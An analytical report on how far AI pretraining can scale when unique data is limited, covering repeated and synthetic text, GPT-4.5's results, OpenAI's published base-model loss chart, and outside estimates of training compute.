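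The team considers a difference of that size negligible, and it made no difference to the models' scores on tasks. It is less negligible beside the gains from scaling up. By the formulas in the first section, ten times GPT-4's compute would lower the loss by about 1.5% to 2%, so a penalty of 0.5% would cancel between a quarter and a third of the improvement. (The two percentages come from different models and texts, so the comparison is rough.)

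To predict the effect of repetition, the researchers replaced the number of training tokens D in the scaling law with a smaller, "effective" number:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the team estimated it at about 15 from its experiments. Early repeats are worth almost as much as new text, but later ones add less and less, and no number of passes can make the text worth more than 16 times its original amount. The table applies the formula to 10 trillion unique tokens.

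| Passes | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent in fresh tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 37 |
| 8 | 80 | 66 |
| 16 | 160 | 105 |
| 40 | 400 | 149 |
| No limit | No limit | 160 |

A compute-optimal run with ten times GPT-4's estimated compute needs about 26 trillion tokens. By this formula, a developer with only 10 trillion could get the same value from fewer than three passes over them. A run with a hundred times the compute needs 82 trillion tokens. Matching that would take about 11 passes over the same 10 trillion, and processing the extra repeats would add roughly a third to the compute. If the formula holds at ten times GPT-4's compute, a general shortage of text would not have prevented OpenAI from training a good model at that scale, though a shortage of particular kinds of text could have.

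Muennighoff and colleagues also tried supplementing limited text with computer code. They found that adding Python programs could double the effective amount of training data, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

The formula badly underestimated the final loss in some runs with very many passes. In those runs, the loss stopped falling and began to rise, but the formula's predicted loss can only flatten out.

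### Overfitting, and ways to delay it

The rise comes from overfitting, in which the model memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Kim and colleagues studied how far a developer could postpone this with unlimited compute. Most of their tests used only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training settings, a 300-million-parameter model got worse after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

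They found that stronger weight decay helped a great deal. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a pattern survives only if the data keeps reinforcing it. The usual setting is 0.1, and the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times higher. With that change, larger models were consistently better:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

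The researchers achieved a loss below 3.43 with an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models. They trained each model separately on the same text, with a different random start and a different order of data, and averaged the models' predictions. One explanation for the improvement is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns, and different models learn different ones. The researchers estimate that using ever more and ever larger models would lower the loss to 3.17, which would take 5.17 times as much text with the usual method.

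That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and its gain was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. The gain from a single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much.

If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's settings imply, the ensemble used about 11,000 times as much compute as one compute-optimal model making a single pass. Doing the same with 10 trillion tokens would take around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 16,000 times the compute estimated for GPT-4. A developer can get part of the gain with much less compute, but the largest gains are out of reach for now because frontier runs have nowhere near "infinite compute".

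Kim and colleagues also tested their methods by training an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on all 73 billion available tokens scored 39.2%. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, which seems generous because some of the gain reflects a weak baseline. The model with 73 billion tokens used older training settings, and smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% with 4 billion tokens. Strong weight decay didn't help in this test.

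Xu and colleagues tried hiding random tokens in the model's input while it learned to predict the next token, so that it couldn't rely on memorised passages. Combined with strong weight decay, this had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but each training step required running the model twice.

They took the idea from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argued that diffusion models get more out of repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with the usual weight decay. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. A diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound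 on its true loss, so the second result does not show that the ordinary model is better. But most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from testing the ordinary model with badly chosen settings.

### Corrections to the formulas

Muennighoff and colleagues had advised developers with limited text to train a smaller model for more passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained hundreds of models, fitted the usual scaling law to the runs with a single pass, and used it to predict the others as though every repeated token were new. The real losses were higher, and they rose faster with each pass. The difference was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. In its simplest form, their formula adds a penalty for overfitting:

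L = E + A / N^α + B / (U · (1 + R))^β + P · R · N / U

The first three terms are the ordinary scaling law, with repeated tokens counted as much as new ones. The last term grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. P measures how easily the training method overfits. Repeating tokens therefore both helps and harms the model, and beyond some point the harm is greater.

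The team then used each formula to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They trained these models and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaling law, repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
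| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Lovelace and colleagues trace the earlier advice to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues borrowed for their formula. The constants came from a scaling law fitted to Hoffmann's experiments, which used different software and differently prepared text. They explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's own single-pass runs, which had no repeated text, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. Additional parameters appeared to lose their value quickly with the borrowed constants but hardly did with the new ones, which also brought the two sets of experiments into agreement.

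The penalty also helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed such strong weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but it made models slightly worse when they saw every text only once. Stronger weight decay therefore helps only developers with enough compute to repeat text heavily.

Xu and colleagues' formula, SoftQ, lets the data penalty depend on model size, which the original scaling law does not. It combines the shortages of parameters and text before they affect the loss:

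L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The term with N dominates when the model is much too small for its text, and more text then barely helps, while the term with U dominates when the model is large. The constant ρ sets how sharply the formula shifts between the two. The team fitted several formulas to runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens and used them to predict the results of runs with 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the original form and 0.033 for Muennighoff and colleagues' version. SoftQ also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues better.

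A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use Lovelace and colleagues' formula to choose how many passes to make over the data. The SoftQ formula instead predicts the loss once the developer has found the best number of passes and the best weight decay, however much compute that takes.

### Text written by models

Language models can generate enough synthetic text for training. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. Researchers disagree about whether training on such text helps.

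The pessimistic case rests on model collapse, which Villalobos and colleagues describe with reference to Shumailov and others (2023). When each model trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with every generation. Chance alone can start this. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that imitates human writing perfectly writes a million documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it or pass it on. Over many generations, rare material gradually disappears and mostly common material is left.

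The argument assumes that each generation of text replaces the last, and that nobody adds human text or checks what the models write. A developer who keeps the original documents can include the rare fact in every training set. Software can also check answers in mathematics, programming and games and discard the wrong ones, though there is no comparable check for ordinary prose. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems.

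Kim and colleagues tested the mixed case under controlled conditions. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of human text and had it generate more text without a prompt. They then trained a new model of the same size from scratch on both kinds of text. The new model clearly outperformed its teacher and reached a loss of roughly 3.43, the limit their formula gave for a single model of any size. This is surprising, because the generated text contains no information the teacher did not already have. One theory is that the new model learns some patterns from the teacher and others on its own, and so works like a small ensemble.

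Generated text can also reduce the compute needed to run an ensemble. The researchers distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single 300-million-parameter model by training it on human text mixed with text the ensemble had generated. The best ordinary model of that size had a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.36 for the distilled model. The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the compute to run.

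Developers can also use a model to rewrite existing documents. According to Xu and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Kim and others found that the loss on web text kept falling as they added more rewritten versions. Rewriting gives the model being trained new wordings of the same facts, so it should lead to less memorisation than repeating the original text. It can't supply facts that no document contains. If the rewriting model was trained on a much larger body of text, it may also add some of that knowledge to the new versions, and the experiment would then overstate how much a model can learn from the original text alone.

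Kim and colleagues note that the most optimistic previous study, by Gerstgrasser and others (2024), compared models trained with unequal compute and unequal data. Kim and colleagues' own tests use equal data but are tiny. Their results don't contradict the sources who said that synthetic text had disappointed Google in pretraining, because large models may already have learned most of what another model can write for them.

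The controlled results are compatible with model collapse, because Kim and colleagues added generated text to human text, while the collapse experiments replaced the human text. A developer can choose whether to add or replace when it generates the text itself. It has less control when it collects new web pages, because it may not know which ones a model wrote, so the human share of its data could fall unintentionally. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the risk of model collapse as the reason for filtering out automatically generated pages.

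### From small experiments to frontier runs

The experiments are far smaller than the runs they might inform.

| Experiments or model | Largest model in the main tests | Most unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 178 billion tokens |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion, in ensembles of five | 1.6 billion |
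| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion per token | Up to 33 trillion |

The small models also had far more parameters per unique token than a frontier model would. The 2.2-billion-parameter model that Lovelace and colleagues recommended had 4.4, while a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would have about 0.13 if its developer had 10 trillion unique tokens. In their simplest formula, the penalty for each extra pass would then be more than 30 times smaller. Overfitting should therefore be a much smaller problem for a frontier developer than it was for these researchers, and the falling value of repeated text should matter more. The team warns that its fitted exponents may not hold at frontier scale. Still, a few passes over good general text look fairly safe. The most direct support for this comes from the runs by Muennighoff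 and colleagues, the largest of the four.

Predictions of the actual loss are much less secure. Kim and colleagues fitted curves to see how the loss would fall with more text, and theirs level off between 1.89 and 1.96. For a very large model without hidden tokens, SoftQ gives

L = 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125

with U in billions. At 10 trillion tokens this comes to 1.02, far below the level that Kim and colleagues' curves never reach. The two teams measured loss in somewhat different ways, but they trained on text from the same collection, and both formulas fit their own data well. A difference of 0.9 is more than 20 times what ten times GPT-4's compute would be expected to bring. No developer could decide whether to pay for a run on the basis of either curve.

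The tests also used random samples of general web text, in which every part is about equally scarce. A frontier developer is more likely to have plenty of ordinary prose but too little mathematics or code, and to repeat only the scarce part. Near-duplicates can also make it hard to count how often text is repeated. If a popular explanation appears on ten websites in slightly different words, a developer who makes four passes over the data trains the model on it forty times. Microsoft's engineers suspected that near-duplicates had spoiled their science-heavy mixture, but only for a larger model trained for longer.

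Finally, developers can learn little from models this small about the abilities they hope to sell. Xu and colleagues report that hiding tokens raised their 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%, but guessing gets 50%.

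## Measurements of what more pretraining bought

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with a much larger pretraining run and published its test scores in February 2025. In November 2026 it also published the losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards.

### GPT-4.5 at launch

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its chat model from May 2024, and with its reasoning models. The SimpleQA scores in the table come from OpenAI's launch page. The other scores come from Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*, which reproduces OpenAI's results.

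| Test | Task | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| MMMLU | Exam questions in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| MMMU | Exam questions with images | 74.4% | 69.1% | Not given |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
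| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Paid freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with the largest gains on mathematics and factual questions. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did far better than either at mathematics and fixing software. The blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that o3-mini was also 50 times cheaper. On a test of freelance programming, however, GPT-4.5 completed jobs worth $186,125 and o3-mini only $89,625. Perhaps broad knowledge matters more in freelance work than in fixing a bug that has already been described.

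The SimpleQA results are the most informative about pretraining, because that is when a model learns most of its facts. OpenAI also reported how often each model made up an answer: 37.1% of the time for GPT-4.5, 61.8% for GPT-4o and 44% for the reasoning model o1, which answered 47% correctly. Adding correct and made-up answers together shows that GPT-4.5 attempted 99.6% of the questions and GPT-4o all of them, while o1 left 9% unanswered. GPT-4.5 therefore made up fewer answers than GPT-4o almost entirely because it had learned more facts, not because it declined more questions.

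Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the kind of question. Two equally good models would each win half. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). Altman had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called it "a nothing burger". Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

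These comparisons explain why customers were unimpressed, but they don't isolate the effect of pretraining. GPT-4o had better post-training than the original GPT-4, and o3-mini was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Measuring the benefit of a larger pretraining run would require comparing GPT-4.5 with models built the same way using less compute.

### Extrapolating from Llama 3

Lacking such models from OpenAI, tmychow used Meta's. Within eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Training methods had little time to improve in that period, so tmychow assumed that differences in the models' benchmark scores came mainly from pretraining compute. tmychow then fitted a relationship between compute and scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend.

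The extrapolation from the largest Llama model to GPT-4.5 is fairly short. Llama 3 405B used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. tmychow assumed that GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 ten times as much, which is about seven times the compute of Llama 3 405B. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has to be extrapolated much further to reach even GPT-4.

The tenfold figure is less certain than tmychow's wording ("we know") suggests because, according to Mark Chen, OpenAI's tenfold target included efficiency gains. If the run used less than ten times GPT-4's compute, the trend would predict a lower score, and GPT-4.5 would compare better with that prediction.

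A more serious problem is that the method assumes OpenAI's training recipe was equal to Meta's. If OpenAI got more out of each unit of compute, GPT-4.5 should have scored well above Meta's line, and only reaching it would have been a disappointment. tmychow therefore tried a second method, starting from GPT-4's own scores and assuming that training becomes four times as efficient each year. That is a 16-fold gain over two years, so with ten times the compute, GPT-4.5 would have had 160 times GPT-4's effective compute. This method gave a very similar result to the first.

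But a 160-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the model's name. OpenAI's convention is to raise the version number by one for a hundredfold gain in effective compute, so this model would have been GPT-5. If the true gain was tenfold, as Chen's account implies, the second method's prediction for GPT-4.5 was too high. The model met that prediction anyway, so in that case something other than pretraining must have raised its scores.

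The Llama comparison is reasonable evidence that GPT-4.5 as sold did not fall far below the trend, but it can't show how much of that was due to the larger pretraining run. Post-training is the obvious other explanation. A reader who commented on tmychow's article pointed out that post-training had become more effective with each generation, and perhaps more focused on the tests that developers report. The reader wrote that its effect is very hard to know without access to the base models.

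tmychow also predicted that developers would return to pretraining, for economic reasons. Reinforcement learning has to cover many subjects one by one, and training in one can damage ability in another. For example, models trained to chat play chess worse than models closer to their pretrained state. Reasoning models also write many tokens before they answer. If a larger model costs five times as much per token but needs less than a fifth of the tokens, it is the cheaper one to run. Whether OpenAI did return to pretraining, and with what success, became visible a year and a half later.

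### The loss of OpenAI's base models

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published a chart of the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models on company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits tied to this measure, but the chart also provides a measurement of the models before post-training, which tmychow's reader had lacked.

In the post, OpenAI describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program that predicts a file well can store it in little space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. A token that the model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. A million tokens of the test code would take up around 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, and 137 kilobytes at the loss of 0.76 that a later model reached.

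The loss also converts into perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The reciprocal of perplexity is the typical probability the model gives the right token. The table gives both figures for the losses Pachocki names, with the abilities he connects to them.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
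|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been testing its models on unsolved mathematics problems for over a year. Pachocki says that after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about began arriving one after another in a Slack thread. He expects similar surprises at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

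On Zvi's reading of the chart, the loss stayed flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for a lower loss at GPT-4.5, and began falling again with GPT-5.3. Newer models matched GPT-4.5 at around GPT-5.5, and the loss was much lower by GPT-6.2 Astra, the last released model on the chart. An unreleased model has a still lower loss. The loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at about 0.76, nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and almost all of the 0.15 drop came after GPT-5.2.

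### A plateau in the products

The chart contradicts the claim that pretraining had hit a wall by late 2024. GPT-4.5's troubles did the most to start that claim, and its developers were disappointed with the training run. But the run lowered the loss, and GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any earlier OpenAI model and any that OpenAI released over about the next year.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation of his argument from the year before that pretraining was still improving but had become "boring" while reinforcement learning drew most of the attention. That is right about GPT-4.5 and 2026, but it otherwise overstates the progress between GPT-4's release and 2026. Apart from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon announced it would withdraw, OpenAI sold no model with a base much better than GPT-4's until 2026. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress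 from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

OpenAI could have built its next products on GPT-4.5, but post-training a larger model takes more testing. Epoch AI adds that the company was short of time because of pressure from rivals, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. The flat stretch was therefore partly a choice, though reporters' sources also described failed pretraining work in 2025.

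Loss can also stay flat from one release to the next while methods improve. According to tmychow, models such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and at least as good. If OpenAI matched GPT-4's loss with a base model a quarter of the size, its methods had improved a great deal, and it used the improvement to make the model cheaper rather than lower the loss.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether larger runs, better methods or both explain the drop in 2026. OpenAI credits both but doesn't say how much each contributed. Free Press Journal reports that, according to the post, AI systems had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

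The curve alone can't show how much compute the improvement was worth, because nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect predictor could reach on this code. The table shows how much more effective compute it would take to go from 0.91 to 0.76 if ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above that floor, as the scaling formula implies for web text. The floors in the table are invented for illustration.

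| Assumed floor | Removable loss at 0.91 | Removable loss at 0.76 | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 260 times |

The floor on the loss can't be zero, because nobody can predict code perfectly, and a floor much above 0.65 would rule out the losses that Pachocki expects soon. The remaining range is still so wide that the same fall in loss could reflect either an ordinary increase in scale or one larger than the hundredfold increase from one GPT number to the next.

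### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artefact. Zvi is not convinced, but allows that it is possible. The most concrete worry is that OpenAI changed tokenizers, from cl100k in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to o200k in GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the chart corrects for this.

A new tokenizer changes the loss because the loss is an average per token. If each token covers more text, it is harder to predict, so the average rises even though the model is no worse. Suppose, for illustration, that o200k encodes the same code in 5% fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. A newer model with a loss of 0.91 would be better than GPT-4, by roughly the amount that the formula for web text predicts from ten times the compute.

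Some of the flat stretch could therefore be an artifact of the tokenizer change, if o200k does use fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. The steep fall is harder to explain this way because it came long after the switch. The change also shouldn't affect GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since OpenAI released both after GPT-4o and presumably used the newer tokenizer for both.

Another doubt about OpenAI's chart is that it covers only code, which is an unusual kind of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, criticise the common practice of reporting perplexity on a single undivided corpus, because any such corpus mixes different kinds of text. Their benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 kinds. A developer that put more code into its training mixture would probably lower its loss on code without improving much at history or law. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to add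 code as coding became a more important product. Raschka, who welcomes the chart, mentions the share of code in the mixture as one of the dull details that may produce gains.

Test code could also have leaked into the training data. OpenAI kept the test files out of training, but programmers copy functions from one file to another, and later models may have trained on newer company code that contains the same passages. A model that had learned OpenAI's coding habits would predict the test code better without being more capable in general. Nobody has shown that this happened.

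The test set is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the large changes in loss. If the set had only 100,000 tokens and the per-token loss had a standard deviation of 2, the average would be uncertain by about 0.006. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true uncertainty could be several times larger, but still far below 0.15. That uncertainty might matter for the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

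### Microsoft's result on the same test

The best response to these doubts came from outside OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that Microsoft had tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. In his statement, which Zvi reproduces, Suleyman gives the model's loss as 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is equivalent to a perplexity of 2.27, or a typical probability of 44%.

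Suleyman warns against comparing different companies' scores, but he makes an exception here because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. For other developers he suggests bits per byte, which is the total number of bits a model needs to encode a file divided by the file's size in bytes. That size doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. He also wants other test sets, since few companies will ever have access to OpenAI's code.

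MAI-2 Base's loss was about 0.09 lower than GPT-4's, so at least that much of the improvement was available to a competitor. If OpenAI's losses had fallen only because its models had absorbed the company's own code, another developer's model should have done noticeably worse. The result doesn't rule out that both companies trained on more code. Microsoft also made the measurement itself and has unusually close access to OpenAI's technology, and outsiders can't check what was in MAI-2 Base's training data.

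Microsoft's figure also helps estimate GPT-4.5's loss. On Zvi's reading, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. If OpenAI's losses kept falling between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-4.5's loss is between 0.82 and 0.91. The formula for web text predicts a gain of 0.03 or 0.04 from ten times the compute, which would fit in that range. Code differs from web text, so this is only a rough check, but nothing in it suggests that GPT-4.5's pretraining fell short of forecast, which is consistent with what Chen said when the model came out.

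Google and Anthropic have not published anything similar. Anthropic may be unable to for now. Zvi notes that it is in a quiet period until 14 December, following its stock-market listing, and that anything it discloses could expose it to legal challenge.

### From lower loss to better products

Pachocki accepts that the measure leaves out the effects of post-training. This helps when testing whether larger or better pretraining runs still lower the loss, because post-training can't inflate the result, but it is a weakness when the chart is used to judge how capable the models are. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the chart, even though GPT-4 answered directly and GPT-5.2 belonged to a generation trained to reason through hard problems.

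Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. He says that GPT-4's base model could already make good use of intermediate steps, and that this led OpenAI to develop its reasoning models. If he is right, the products of 2024 and 2025 relied on a base model that OpenAI had built by early 2023. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because whenever a model gains an ability at constant loss, one can say that the ability was already there.

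The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics is open to a similar doubt. Zvi believes Pachocki's account of what happened but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models was improving at once. OpenAI changed its post-training and its methods for running models on long problems over the same period. A cleaner test would give two base models with different losses the same post-training and the same problems. OpenAI may have done this privately, but its chart doesn't separate the effect of lower loss from the effects of the other changes.

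According to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS, a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can assign sensible probabilities to the next token of a program and still give a user false information about that program.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how far loss and usefulness can diverge. It has the lowest loss of any released model on OpenAI's chart. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi reports that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that most feedback was negative. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

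## Estimates of training compute and where it went

OpenAI's chart shows the loss of each base model but not the compute used to train it. Outsiders have to estimate the compute to tell whether developers trained much larger models after GPT-4. Most published estimates come from Epoch AI.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and its number of training tokens, C ≈ 6ND gives the compute. Otherwise an outsider can start from the machines:

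C ≈ chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, though Microsoft reported about 20% for MAI-Base-1.

tmychow applied both methods to GPT-4, using leaked details. A model with 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens would need 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 days, at 33% of their peak speed, would come to 2.0 × 10²⁵. The close match is reassuring, but OpenAI has confirmed none of the inputs.

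For many later models, outsiders know neither the design nor the hardware used to train them, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure.

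Estimates made this way can't show how much extra compute improves a model's scores, because the method assumes that a better score means more compute. They are also too high for models trained with better methods than those used to fit the curves. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by whether the 90% interval extends a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. It gives GPT-4 as an example of the widest grade. Taken literally, that would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range seems too wide, since two sets of leaked details about the model agree.

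| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Low precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | High precision |
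| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Not given |

The GPT-4.5 figure in the table is probably too low. When Epoch AI separately estimated the cost of the run, it put the hardware at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40% utilisation those ranges give 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two to nine times the table's figure. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 analysis, estimates about 3 × 10²⁶.

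GPT-4.5 may therefore have used from 3 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. Mark Chen's statement that OpenAI aimed for a tenfold increase, including efficiency gains, fits the lower part of that range better. The uncertainty matters for judging Orion because a modest improvement is about what the scaling laws predict from three times the compute, but would be a disappointment from 27 times.

The largest runs nonetheless kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The estimate is based on the five largest models at any time.

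But the largest models were often not the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The publication Transformer reports that the next version, Grok 4, was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

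### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that it was very likely lower than GPT-4.5's, which would make GPT-5 the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

Developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new reasoning methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million and tripling post-training another $4 million, so a developer would start with post-training.

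Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match it on top of only $20 million of pretraining, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. (The real sums were probably larger. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at around $500 million and expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less.)

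This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself to get an even better model. Epoch AI argues that the methods were too new. Getting them to work on a model that large would have taken more trial runs and training tasks than OpenAI had time for, with Anthropic ahead at coding. So OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released it in August.

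The supply of GPUs was also an obstacle. By OpenAI's old convention, GPT-5 would have needed a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this would take about 800,000 H100s running for months, and he estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025. Even a run half as large, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would have tied up about half of those GPUs for three months, which You thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

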